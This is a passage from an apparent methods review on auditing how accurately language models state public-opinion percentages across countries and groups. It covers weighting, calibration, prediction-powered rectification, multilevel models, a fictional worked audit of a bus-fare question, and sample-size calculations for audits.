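Models also don't seem to simply absorb what people believe about one another. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how observers would react when someone broke a social norm. When the observer was a stranger, 60% of the answers were "do nothing". All six models tested, including GPT-5.2, leaned toward harsher reactions such as gossip and confrontation. The study compared the models' answers with people's expectations of each other, so a model that repeated those expectations would have scored well.

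### Countries that come out too similar

If a model has little information about a country, it may use a general picture of how people think instead. Its estimates for different countries will then be too similar.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared survey results from 90 societies with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models estimated the average rating that participants in each society gave to each of 150 scenarios, which combined an everyday behavior with a situation. Their estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. For a typical scenario, the correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the survey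 averages was 0.23 to 0.33.

The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in behavior that some consider vulgar. If so, the models' accuracy depends on whether anyone has described the difference, and a country could produce plenty of text that never describes it.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, whether prompted in English or Arabic. When countries share a language, a model may have little way to distinguish which country a text came from.

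When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth had the United States second. The real American ratings were only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90, so the models' default ratings resembled their own estimates for the United States more than they resembled actual American opinion.

Suchecki and Florès found related evidence in simulated respondents from 28 European countries. They predicted people's answers to fifteen questions from 31 personal attributes, then divided the predictable part among the attributes according to how much each one added. Country accounted for 32.3% of the predictable part of people's answers, 13.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 8.9% for GPT-5-mini's.

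Only GPT-5-mini neglected country, although country's share was small in both models. Those shares are of totals that differ greatly, because the descriptions determined the models' answers far more than they determined people's. As a share of the total variation in human answers, country contributed 6.0% in people, 8.7% in Gemini and 3.7% in GPT-5-mini. Gemini's answers varied more by country than people's did, but country's share was small because Gemini reacted even more strongly to everything else.

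The descriptions also included 21 personal values, and the models relied on whichever value resembled the question. When the question was about reducing income differences, a person's view of equal treatment accounted for 67.0% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14.1% of the predictable part of people's answers, for which country was the best predictor. A request for a stated percentage contains no such values, so the 8.9% can't be applied to it. Suchecki and Florès cite other work on the same survey, in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Models evidently have some knowledge of countries, but they may not use it when the prompt offers an easier cue.

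### People missing within a country

A model can estimate national opinion correctly and still be wrong about groups within the country. If a group is missing from the training text, the national estimate can also be wrong. People who are offline, older people and speakers of minority languages are the most likely to be missing, and there is little evidence about any of these groups.

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared the accuracy of simulated survey answers across some groups in Chile. The study built simulated respondents from the 1,482 participants in a face-to-face survey from August and September 2024 and compared their answers to sixteen questions with the participants' own. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women or between urban and rural areas. Its accuracy was no lower for people aged 60 or older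 than for those under 30, and it was about 3 points higher for people aged 45 to 59.

These results are weak evidence that the groups are equally well covered. Three models matched 94.0% of individual answers about trust in political parties, with an average precision (how often a given answer was right when the model chose it) of 88.3%. That precision is 0.94 squared, which a model would get by giving everyone the same answer when 94% of people gave it. Two models' scores for trust in Congress show the same pattern. A model that gives one answer to everyone will look equally accurate for villagers and city dwellers whenever both groups distrust politicians equally, even if it has no information about villagers. On the state of the economy, where Chileans were more divided, no model matched more than about 55% of answers. González-Bustamante and colleagues didn't test for differences by education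 or social class, which may be more closely related to who writes online.

Models can also misrepresent groups that are online. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) cites an earlier comparison with a nationally representative US survey, in which models underestimated Black Americans' climate beliefs.

The reference survey may leave out the same people as the training text. The Chilean survey excludes Easter Island and other provinces that are hard to reach. Liu and colleagues note that the World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into languages that at least 15% of a population speak as their first language. Speakers of smaller languages therefore have to answer in another language or not at all. If a model and a survey both miss a group, agreement between them is not evidence about that group.

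To test whether a model's figure covers people who are offline, an auditor needs a face-to-face survey that records internet use. The auditor can then compare the model's figure with the survey results for internet users and for everyone. In the country where 60% of people are offline, support for the sugar tax would be 60% among internet users and 48% overall, so a figure of 59% from the model would probably describe only the internet users. The same comparison works for age and language if the survey includes enough people from each group.

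### Missing text, few polls or a weak survey

If a language model is inaccurate about public opinion in a country, the reason could be that people there write little online, that pollsters rarely question them, or that the reference survey is bad. These three problems often occur together in poor countries.

The evidence that missing text explains poor matches is suggestive at best. Liu and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 questions without naming a country. Its stated distributions were closest to answers in the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from those in Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Liu and colleagues suggest that abundant English and Spanish text could be the reason. But DeepSeek-R1 handles Chinese well and still didn't match China closely, while it matched Mongolia surprisingly well, so they conclude that the amount of text isn't enough to predict the match.

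In the tests by Bang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 did much worse on Afrobarometer questions than on Pew questions. Africans may be missing from the training text, or the model may have memorized fewer African polls. An auditor could separate the two explanations by comparing, within one country, questions that pollsters repeat every year with questions they have just asked for the first time. The country's people write just as much in either case, so if the model does badly only on the new questions, its accuracy on the repeated ones probably came from memorized polls.

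Reference surveys are weak in some countries. *LKValues* (2026), a study of Sri Lankan values, used an online survey that aimed for 385 participants and got 205 in thirty days. Even a random sample of that size would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, and an online survey can't include people who are offline. A model's estimate that differed from the survey's by 10 points might be closer to actual public opinion.

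In Eriksson and colleagues' study, students made up 70% of participants in the average society, so the survey was a poor sample of whole populations. To check whether this explained the models' errors, the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about students, which raised the correlation with the students' answers only from 0.28 to 0.30. Correcting for random noise raised the four models' average correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. The survey's weaknesses therefore explain little of the poor match, although a nationally representative survey might give a different result.

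The same study points to a fourth explanation. Errors were smaller in more developed societies, but most of that pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its survey ratings varied between scenarios. A model whose estimates are close to the average society's ratings will do well wherever people are near that average. Its estimates for rich countries may therefore be accurate even if it has little information about them.

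This explanation could also apply to the 125-country study, which related accuracy to internet use and to income separately, without controlling for other factors. The survey's interviewers also mostly telephoned people in rich countries and visited them in poor ones, and people may be more willing to promise money in person. Controlling for the mode of interview and the size of each country's gap would show how much of the decline in accuracy could still be due to missing text and missing polls.

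## Correction studies: weighting and adjusting a model's figures

Some groups answer surveys more readily than others, and pollsters correct much of the resulting error by weighting. If some groups also count for too much in a model's figures, weighting might correct those figures too. It requires the percentage of each group that holds a given opinion, which a model will estimate on request, and each group's share of the population, which a census provides.

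### What weighting assumes

Poststratification averages the groups' figures, weighting each by its census share. With education alone there are two groups. Pollsters who also want to adjust for age, sex and region soon have hundreds, many with three or four respondents each. A percentage based on four people is mostly noise. *Multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP), which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews, estimates each group's support partly from its own answers and partly from the pattern in similar groups, relying more on the pattern when the group has fewer respondents.

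Both methods require that, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who don't. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) points out that nobody can test this condition, because doing so would require the missing answers.

Similarly, a model's figure for a group such as graduates must be right for the whole group, including those who have never written about taxes.

### Adding up the groups

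An auditor asks a model, in three separate conversations, what share of graduates, of other adults and of all adults support the sugar tax. The model states 80%, 50% and 68%. Graduates are 35% of adults, so the group figures imply a total of

$$0.35\times 80 + 0.65\times 50 = 60.5$$

which is 7.5 points below the total the model stated. To find the weight on graduates that would produce 68%, the auditor solves

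$$80w + 50(1-w) = 68$$

and gets *w* = 18 ÷ 30, or 60%. The model's total fits a country in which 60% of adults are graduates.

The auditor can tell without a reference survey that the three figures can't all be right, but the 60% doesn't show which one is wrong. The model may have given graduates too much weight, perhaps because graduates write more. It may also have repeated a total from a poll of likely voters, or exaggerated the difference between the groups. If it had given 62% for other adults instead of 50%, the same total of 68% would have implied almost exactly the correct share of graduates.

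Repeating the check on other questions helps to separate these explanations. If the implied weight is near 60% on forty unrelated questions, too much weight on graduates becomes a credible cause. If the weight varies widely between questions, the model probably produces each figure separately. GPT-4o's exit-poll predictions in 2024 were closer to this second pattern, because the electorate they implied changed with the subject.

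The check works best on questions where the groups' answers differ widely. If graduates and others differ by 30 points, a 3-point change in the stated total moves the implied weight by 10 points. If they differ by only 6 points, the same change moves the weight by 50 points.

Recent models still fail this kind of test on population counts, which are easier to look up than opinions. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) asked models for the populations of US census tracts and of the smaller areas that make up each tract. The median gap between a model's tract figure and the sum of its figures for the parts was 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7, more than variation between runs would produce.

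Figures that add up can still be badly wrong. Suppose a good survey finds 60% support among graduates and 35% among others, or about 44% overall. The model's 68% is then 24 points too high. Weighting graduates by their correct share removes 7.5 points of that error and leaves about 17, because the group figures are themselves 20 and 15 points too high. A model whose figures were 80% for graduates, 50% for others and 60.5% overall would pass the check and still be about 17 points too high overall. So would a model whose figure was 61% for every group and overall, whatever the groups' sizes.

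### Simulated respondents that don't add up

In real survey data, the weighted results for detailed groups always combine to match the results for broader groups, because the percentages for Black men, for men and for everyone all come from the same individual answers. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) tested whether this also holds for simulated respondents. The researchers gave GPT-4 and three Llama models questions on abortion and unauthorized immigrants from the 2020 American National Election Studies, describing the respondent with zero to four characteristics (sex, race, education and religion). They took the answers from the token probabilities, combined those for detailed groups using the survey's weights, and compared the results with the models' answers for broader groups.

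On abortion, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model mostly chose the option that a woman should always be able to obtain one when the descriptions contained up to three characteristics. When religion was added, their most common answer became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. About half of the survey's participants had chosen the first position and fewer than a quarter the second, so the more detailed simulation produced the wrong leading answer.

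Li and colleagues also report that GPT-4's accuracy for women fell from about 0.5 when the prompt described only "a woman" to about 0.35 when they added up the answers for more detailed groups. Their accuracy score is the chance that an answer drawn from the model matches one drawn from a real person in the group. This score favors lopsided answers. On abortion, reproducing the real percentages exactly would have scored only 0.44 on average, while always giving each group's most common answer would have scored 0.56. The score of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the direct answers had the right percentages, and the switch in the leading answer is the stronger evidence of inconsistency.

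On immigration the levels agreed much better, but because the models understated disagreement. The three larger models put more than 95% of the probability on a single answer for nearly every group, while only about 30% of the groups in the survey were that close to unanimous. When every group gives the same answer, the weighted average is also that answer, whatever the weights.

### Right percentages, wrong people

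A researcher could adjust simulated answers until the totals for every question match a survey. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether this also makes the simulated people realistic. They had six models play Americans described to them and answer 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. For each real participant, they measured how far that person's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. They then divided the distance that 95% of participants fell within by the corresponding distance between real people. A result of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be.

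| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with the real percentages and the real correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| The six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The six language models, adjusted to the real percentages | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

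The adjustment helped, but the simulated people remained further from real ones than those from a statistical model that contains no language model at all. (The statistical models had an advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same participants they were scored on.)

This doesn't matter to someone who wants only the percentage for one question, but it does matter to a user who asks how opinions are related. Suppose a model correctly puts support among adults at 45% for a sugar tax and 45% for a higher tax on alcohol. The share who support both could be anything from 0% to 45%, and no correction of the two percentages will narrow that range.

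### Calibration: learning from other questions

Weighting can't repair wrong group figures, so a correction needs some human answers. Auditors often have plenty of human answers to other questions. In *calibration*, they use these to estimate how a model's percentages typically differ from survey results, then adjust the model's figures for a question nobody has polled.

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on stated distributions. The researchers asked fifteen models 92 questions on science, US politics and values, and had them state a percentage for each answer option. They also collected single answers and tallied them. Some prompts named no population, and others told the model to imagine being a member of a group, so the target population was vaguer than a pollster would accept. The researchers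 paired each stated share with the actual share, fitted a regression to the pairs from 80% of the questions, and tested it on questions not used to fit it.

Suppose the regression for the sugar-tax model turns out to be

$$\text{corrected share} = 10 + 0.7\times\text{stated share}$$

The calibration line changes a stated 55% for, 30% against and 15% undecided to 48.5%, 31% and 20.5%. If the survey finds 45%, 35% and 20%, this reduces the total variation distance from 10 points to 4. But if the model states 30% support for a policy that only 20% of people support, the same line raises the estimate to 31%, making the error slightly worse. Calibration corrects for a model's usual errors, but it can't correct for an error specific to one question.

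Kambhatla and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.3%, which combines results for stated percentages and counted answers. On their Wasserstein-based scale, where 100 is a perfect match, counted answers rose from about 64 to 85. Stated percentages, averaged over the leading model from each of five families, rose from 80.1 to 85.1. Most of that gain came from weak models. OLMo 2 7B rose from 70.6 to 83.8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 85.4 to 86.6 and fell from 89.3 to 87.7 on the science questions.

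The correction raised scores for groups that a model had described badly and lowered them for some that it had described well, as tends to happen when one regression is used for everybody. Averaged over the five models, the score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1 and the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6.

After calibration, nine of the fifteen combinations of model and method scored exactly 80.3 on the World Values Survey questions with no group named, although their starting scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The simplest explanation is that these regressions gave every option about the same share regardless of the model's figures, which a distance-based score rewards. This would also fit the finding that one to ten example distributions were usually enough, since estimating an average takes very little data. An auditor who tries calibration should therefore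 check that the corrected figures score better than equal shares would, and that they still change when the model's figures do.

### Rectification: measuring the bias on the question itself

A more direct method is to ask a few real people the question, see how far the model's predictions for those people are off, and subtract the average error. Statisticians call this *rectification* or prediction-powered inference. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested it on simulated respondents with the estimator

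$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda\,\hat{y}_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j-\lambda\,\hat{y}_j\right)$$

The first part is the model's average answer, *ŷ*, over *N* people for whom the researcher has only demographic details. The second part is the correction, calculated from *n* people who have also given their real answer, *y*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to rely on the model.

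Suppose a model simulates 10,000 adults and 56% of them support the sugar tax. The researcher then interviews 100 randomly chosen people and finds that 45% support it, while the model had predicted 57% for the same people. The estimate is 56 + (45 − 57), or 44%, if λ is 1, and the small poll's 45% if λ is 0, because the model's figures are then not used.

Krsteski and colleagues used three questions: how many calories Americans had eaten the day before, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. They simulated the answers in four ways, using small open models and GPT-4o mini, and corrected each with 100 human answers. The errors in this table are percentages of the true average answer, not percentage points of opinion.

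| How the researchers simulated answers | Error before | Error after | What 100 interviews were worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic description | 55.6% | 4.3% | 104 |
| Description plus a persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 107 |
| Model trained on earlier waves of the survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 102 |
| Model trained on other survey questions | 86.2% | 3.5% | 101 |

The fall in error should be compared with what the 100 people would have shown on their own. A random sample of 100 has no systematic bias, so the test is whether the model made the estimate more precise. The last column shows that it hardly did. The best result, for calories, was as precise as an estimate from 114 interviews without the model. The method chose λ to minimize the variance, and the average values were 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected estimates relied mostly on the people.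 When the researchers fixed λ at 1, the estimates were much less precise than those from the interviews alone.

How much a model can add depends on ρ, the correlation between its predictions and individual people's answers. With the best λ and a very large list of people to simulate, *n* interviews are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with people's answers, 100 interviews are worth 110. Doubling their value takes a correlation of 0.71. In Hou and Wang's worked example, which assumes a correlation of 0.6, 100 interviews plus predictions for 900 more people are worth about 148 interviews. Predictions that good are rare when the model knows only demographic details. In the survey data behind the Supreme Court question, party correlated at 0.51 with people's answers, but the average correlation across all recorded characteristics was 0.07.

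Correcting the total can also make the estimate for a group less accurate. After one correction to the calorie estimates, the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%, while the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%. Errors also fell in the other five groups the researchers examined.

### What happens with a stated percentage

Rectification cannot make use of a single stated percentage. If the model predicts 56% for everybody, the estimator both adds and subtracts λ × 56, leaving only the average of the interviews.

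Asking for group percentages avoids this problem, but the gain is small. The model that stated 80% for graduates and 50% for others can supply a figure for each adult according to their group. If true support is 60% and 35%, the correlation between these figures and individual answers is 0.24, which makes 100 interviews as precise as 106 would be without the adjustment. Weighting the same interviews by education would gain about as much without a model, because with two groups the model's figures carry no information beyond which group each person belongs to.

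If a survey covered hundreds of small groups, its interviews would reach few or none of the people in many of them. A model's figures might then fill gaps that weighting can't.

### When silence depends on the opinion

The human answers also have to represent the population being studied. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) proposes a correction that accounts for people who don't respond.

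The correction predicts an answer for everyone invited to a survey, using the simulated answer as one input. It then adds the prediction errors of the people who responded, weighting each error by the inverse of that person's probability of responding. If one in five people like a given respondent responds, that respondent's error counts five times.

To test this, Tigre and Souto used data from 2,286 participants in the 2016 American National Election Studies who had rated the two main parties from 0 to 100. A language model had already produced a rating for each participant. The researchers hid some of the human ratings, estimated the average from the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times under each of several rules.

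When the chance of hiding a rating depended on known characteristics, the average error of the corrected estimates was at most 0.03 points, and about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. When the chance depended on the rating itself, the estimates were off by 5.3 points for the Democratic Party and 5.7 for the Republican Party, and at most 0.4% of the intervals contained the true value. A test on simulated shoppers showed the same pattern, with smaller errors.

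A pollster can't tell from the data which of these situations applies. Suppose 45% of adults support the sugar tax, and 24% of supporters but only 16% of everyone else respond to the poll. The poll will find 55% support. If supporters are more likely to respond within every group, weighting won't remove the error. Rectification will then make a correct model estimate worse, moving it from 45% to about 55%, because the method assumes the poll is correct.

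Election pollsters have a partial remedy, since they can compare their estimates with counted votes. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) applies a correction based on this comparison to poststratified estimates for electoral districts. It also shows how easily such a correction can go wrong. The 2024 errors were related to the Black share of a district's population, which suggested a further adjustment, but the 2020 errors showed no such relation.

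### A standard survey model against simulated people

Studies often compare rectification with raw simulated answers, which are easy to beat. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared simulated respondents with the methods that survey statisticians already use for small groups. He registered the design, the methods and the rule for declaring a winner before running the comparison, though a pilot had informed his predictions.

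The task was to estimate the share of Koreans in each of fourteen sex and age groups who used services such as YouTube, messaging apps and paid subscriptions. These are habits rather than opinions. Results from the full survey of 8,675 people were treated as the true values. Each method received data from a sample of 50 to 800 of those people, drawn 200 times, and some methods could also use a panel of simulated Koreans.

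A multilevel model of the MRP family, a technique from the 1990s, was the most accurate of the methods that used only the drawn sample. Its average error fell from 8.8 points with 50 people to 3.0 with 800. With 100 people, it was as accurate as simple group percentages would be with about 384. The 384 figure applies to estimates for small groups, where simple percentages are very noisy, so it isn't directly comparable with the 101 to 114 that Krsteski and colleagues found for whole populations.

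Simulated people were most likely to help when Kim removed one group from the sample entirely. He first used the panel's figure for the missing group as a starting value, to be updated with real answers. There were no real answers from that group, so the estimate never changed, and the error was 14.4 points with both 50 and 800 people. He then measured the panel's bias on the other groups and subtracted it, which lowered the error to 9.5 points with 50 people. The multilevel model's error was 11.1 points at that size, but the difference wasn't consistent enough across draws to count as a win under the registered rule. With 400 people or more, the multilevel model was clearly more accurate.

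The panel had a coverage error of its own. The descriptions of people it drew on included nobody under nineteen, so its "teenagers" were all nineteen, while the survey's were aged ten to nineteen. Adjusting the answers cannot correct this, because the panel has nobody aged ten to eighteen.

In an analysis added after the registered comparison, Kim included the panel's group figures in the multilevel model as another predictor and estimated their weight from the real answers. For missing groups, a panel generated by Gemini reduced the error from 11.1 to 8.3 points with 50 people, and by 0.9 points with 800. A panel from another model, EXAONE, helped much less. This is the most promising use of a model's figures in these studies, but also the most tentative, because nobody has yet repeated it on new data. The method needs only a percentage for each group, so an auditor could try it with percentages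 the model states directly instead of simulated people.

The previous year's survey of 9,699 people was off by 3.7 points on average and was more accurate than every other method when the new sample had only 50 or 100 people.

### When a correction is worth more than a small poll

When a model states a single percentage, it is sensible to average its figure with a poll's, giving more weight to the source with the smaller typical error. If the poll has *n* random respondents, the model's figures are typically as accurate as a poll of *r*, and the two sources' errors are unrelated, the best weighted average is as accurate as a poll of *n* + *r* respondents.

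Hou and Wang consider a poll of about 100 people and a model that is 10 points off but barely varies between runs. The best weight for the model is 20%, which makes the combined estimate about as accurate as a poll of 125 people. An analyst who mistook the small variation between runs for accuracy would give the model 96% of the weight and get an estimate almost 10 points off.

In the tests by Bang and colleagues, the percentages stated by Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of 2026, were on average about as accurate as a truly random sample of 23 people on older questions and 49 on new polls. Adding the model's figures to a poll of 100 people might make it as accurate as a poll of 123 to 149, while adding them to a poll of 1,000 would make almost no difference. But the model was occasionally very far off. If its figure has a third of the weight, a 25-point error moves the combined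 estimate by about 8 points. The gain also shrinks if the model learned from polls that missed the same people as the new poll.

Running the small poll is therefore usually better than correcting a model for a national percentage, if the pollster can reach a reasonably random sample. Fifty responses from an opt-in website are not a random sample, and they can't reliably correct a model either. Correction makes more sense when each interview is expensive, when the model's predictions closely track individual answers, or when the user needs figures for groups too small to poll. In that last case, the analyst should first fit a multilevel model to the available interviews and keep the language model's group figures only if they improve the multilevel model's predictions for groups left out of the fit.

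## A worked audit of one stated percentage

This example and its figures are fictional. An auditor asks an assistant, with web search switched off, roughly what share of people in a country support free bus travel for children. The assistant answers 62%, while three good surveys in that country average 54%. To find the source of the 8-point gap, the auditor repeats the question several times, each time adding one more detail that the surveys specified.

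| What the request specifies | Stated support | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "People", "free bus travel for children" | 62% | |
| Population: all adults living in the country | 60% | −2 |
| Also the surveys' wording: "free bus travel for everyone under 18, paid for from local taxes" | 57% | −3 |
| Also the surveys' date: May 2026 | 56% | −1 |
| Average of the three reference surveys | 54% | −2 |

Each of the model's figures has to be an average of many runs, or the smaller steps could be chance. If single replies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the number of runs per request that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real 1-point change is

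$$\frac{2\times 2^2\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{1^2}\approx 63$$

Six of the 8 points disappear once the request matches the surveys. They still matter, because a user who asked the loose question got 62% with no hint that the figure would be lower if the question mentioned taxes. No survey had asked the loose question, so 62% may still be wrong for it. The 3-point drop from the change in wording is correct only if the same change lowers people's support by about as much, which takes a split-ballot experiment to check.

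The size of each step depends on the order in which the details are added. Suppose adding the exact wording first would have lowered the figure from 62% to 58%, and then naming the population would have lowered it to 57%. Wording would then account for 4 points instead of 3, and population for 1 instead of 2. Neither order is more correct, so the auditor can report both, or average them to get 3.5 points for wording and 1.5 for population. Either way, the auditor should list the steps before starting, because someone free to keep adding details will nearly always find some that close the gap.

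### Why the last 2 points stay unassigned

The auditor judges that the average of the three surveys could plausibly be 3 points off, including errors that all three share. True support is then between 51% and 57%, so the model's 56% could be anywhere from 5 points too high to 1 point too low. The remaining 2 points are the model's error minus the surveys' error, and the audit cannot separate the two.

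So the auditor can't tell whether the 2-point difference is the model's error. More runs wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is in the surveys. The majority claim is better supported, since every value from 51% to 57% is more than half.

A leftover of 2 points on one question is very weak evidence about a model. An average leftover of 2 points over a hundred unrelated questions would be much harder to explain by survey error, because pollsters would have to err in the same direction on many subjects.

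### Choosing the questions

Survey archives are the obvious source of a hundred questions, but they contain only what pollsters chose to ask, so the audit has a coverage error of its own. Users also ask about topics nobody has polled, and the model may well do worse on those. An auditor with some money could commission a survey on a few of these topics.

Benchmarks often cover a narrower range of questions than the archives. Meister and colleagues drew their Pew questions from a set of 500 on which groups frequently disagreed, and kept only international questions on which countries disagreed. For the part of SimBench that tests demographic groups, Hu and colleagues kept only questions on which the groups' answers varied significantly. These choices are suitable for testing whether models can tell groups apart, but not for estimating how often users get a bad figure.

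The choice of questions can also change which model looks better. Hu and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions made them more accurate on questions where most people agreed, and less accurate where people were divided. The same training could therefore look harmful on a benchmark of divisive questions and helpful on one of consensus questions.

An auditor who samples from a list with an entry for each time a question was asked will also draw too many repeated questions, which are easier for the model. On weekly Economist/YouGov polls from autumn 2026, Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a random sample of 75 people on questions asked in more than one report, but only as accurate as a sample of 28 on questions asked once.

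Gong and colleagues picked their 84 policy questions by hand, after removing those about factual knowledge and personal experience. A safer method is to write down the rule for what counts as an eligible question, list each eligible question once, and draw at random. The auditor can draw separately from repeated and one-off questions, and then weight the results as a pollster would. Say the typical error is 3 points on repeated questions and 7 on the rest. An audit with equal numbers of each will report 5 points, but if only a tenth of users' questions are of the repeated kind, the figure that matters to users is

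$$0.1\times 3+0.9\times 7=6.6$$

Only the AI companies know what users ask. An outside auditor has to assume a mix of question types, and should publish the results for each type so that readers can apply a different mix.

### Surveys the model can't have seen

In the bus example, the surveys' exact wording and date may have helped the model recall a published result as well as clarifying the question. If so, the audit would reveal little about questions without a published result.

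One way to check whether a model has memorized a survey's results is to ask it. Huang and Lee told three models to give the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey only if they recalled them, and repeated this ten times per question. All three models replied every time that they didn't recall the figures. This is weak evidence against memorization, because a model may be able to reproduce a number without being able to report that the number was in its training data.

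It is better to use surveys that are newer than the model, but a model's training cutoff can be uncertain. Bang and colleagues asked the models for their own cutoffs and got dates between June 2024 and August 2025 from the GPT models, and June 2026 from the Claude models. Models can be wrong about their cutoffs, and *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models at filling in missing survey answers, warns that even officially reported cutoffs can differ from the effective ones. It treats a survey as strictly safe only if the data came out after the model did. A German election survey from early 2025 failed that test for one model because its data came out in June, and the model came out in July. A US health survey whose data came out in August passed.

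Knowing the answers can also influence the auditor's own choices. The same study picked its ten German questions using only the 2021 results, so the 2025 answers couldn't affect the selection. Bang and colleagues set aside two weekly poll reports from November 2026 with 126 questions, fixed every detail of their method, and then ran it once on those reports. Their main findings held.

None of this works for an assistant that searches the web, since it may find the poll. If the pollster cooperates, an auditor can ask the assistant the question between the end of interviewing and the release of the results, and again a week after publication. The first answer tests how well the assistant estimates from older evidence, and the second tests whether it finds the new poll and copies the result correctly.

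### How many questions, paraphrases and runs

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model's percentages are too high on average. The *mean signed error* is the average of stated minus surveyed support, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points from question to question, estimating the mean to within 2 points with 95% confidence takes

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 10}{2}\right)^2\approx 96$$

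questions. Estimating it to within 1 point takes four times as many.

The 10-point error is realistic for a strong model. On older questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was about as accurate as a random sample of 23 people, which has a typical error of 10 points when opinion splits 60–40. The weakest models Bang and colleagues tested were about as accurate as a sample of 7, which has a typical error of 18 to 19 points. Auditing one of those models to the same precision would take about 330 questions.

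The calculation assumes that errors are independent across questions, but questions from the same poll share respondents and a house effect, so their errors are correlated. If the 96 questions come from eight polls with twelve questions each, and errors within a poll have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times as many questions, or about 200. The auditor would need fewer if they were spread over more polls. For their new polls, Bang and colleagues accounted for this correlation by resampling whole poll releases instead of single questions when they calculated uncertainty.

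Asking the model the same questions more often can't make up for asking it about too few questions. The table shows four ways to divide 2,500 requests, assuming errors have a standard deviation of 10 points between questions, 3 between paraphrases of the request and 2 between runs.

| Questions | Paraphrases of each request | Runs of each paraphrase | 95% margin for the mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
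| 100 | 1 | 25 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 points |
| 500 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 points |

The sampling unit is the question, so an auditor who collected 25 replies to each of 100 questions and treated them as 2,500 independent observations would report a margin of error of 0.4 points when the real one is 2.0.

Auditors will run out of good surveys long before they run out of requests, so they can use several paraphrases of the request for each survey question. If one template raises every figure by 2 points, an audit that uses only that template will be 2 points off however many questions it includes. The table shows almost no benefit from paraphrases, but its figures apply only when the effect of a paraphrase differs from question to question.

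Running five paraphrases once each is a reasonable default, with extra runs for any question the auditor wants to discuss on its own. Bang and colleagues found that averaging two runs of the same request improved accuracy by 1% to 3%, while averaging two differently worded requests improved it by 2% to 9%. Repeats may add no information if the model's randomness is set to zero, as Powdthavee and Geiger did so that identical requests would give identical replies.

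Adding more questions won't fix two problems with the mean signed error. First, if all the reference surveys overstate support by 2 points, the mean will be 2 points too low. Second, the mean depends on which answers the auditor counts as positive. An audit that counts "support" as positive on fifty left-wing and fifty right-wing proposals will detect a tendency to overstate support for everything, but a tendency to overstate left-wing opinion will cancel out. To detect that tendency, the auditor can use the same replies to calculate a second mean that counts the left-wing answer as positive.

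### Separate scores for percentages, majorities and ranges

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) argues against combining all the results for simulated respondents into one grade, because the weights would be arbitrary and the grade could hide trade-offs. In the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individual answers best of four models, but others sometimes matched the spread of opinion more closely. The argument also applies to stated percentages, because users rely on them in different ways.

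For the percentages, the auditor can report the mean signed error, the mean absolute error, and the model's distance from the survey compared with the baselines. Scoring the average answer and the spread separately, as Gong and colleagues did, shows whether a model far from the survey gets the average opinion wrong or misstates how much people agree.

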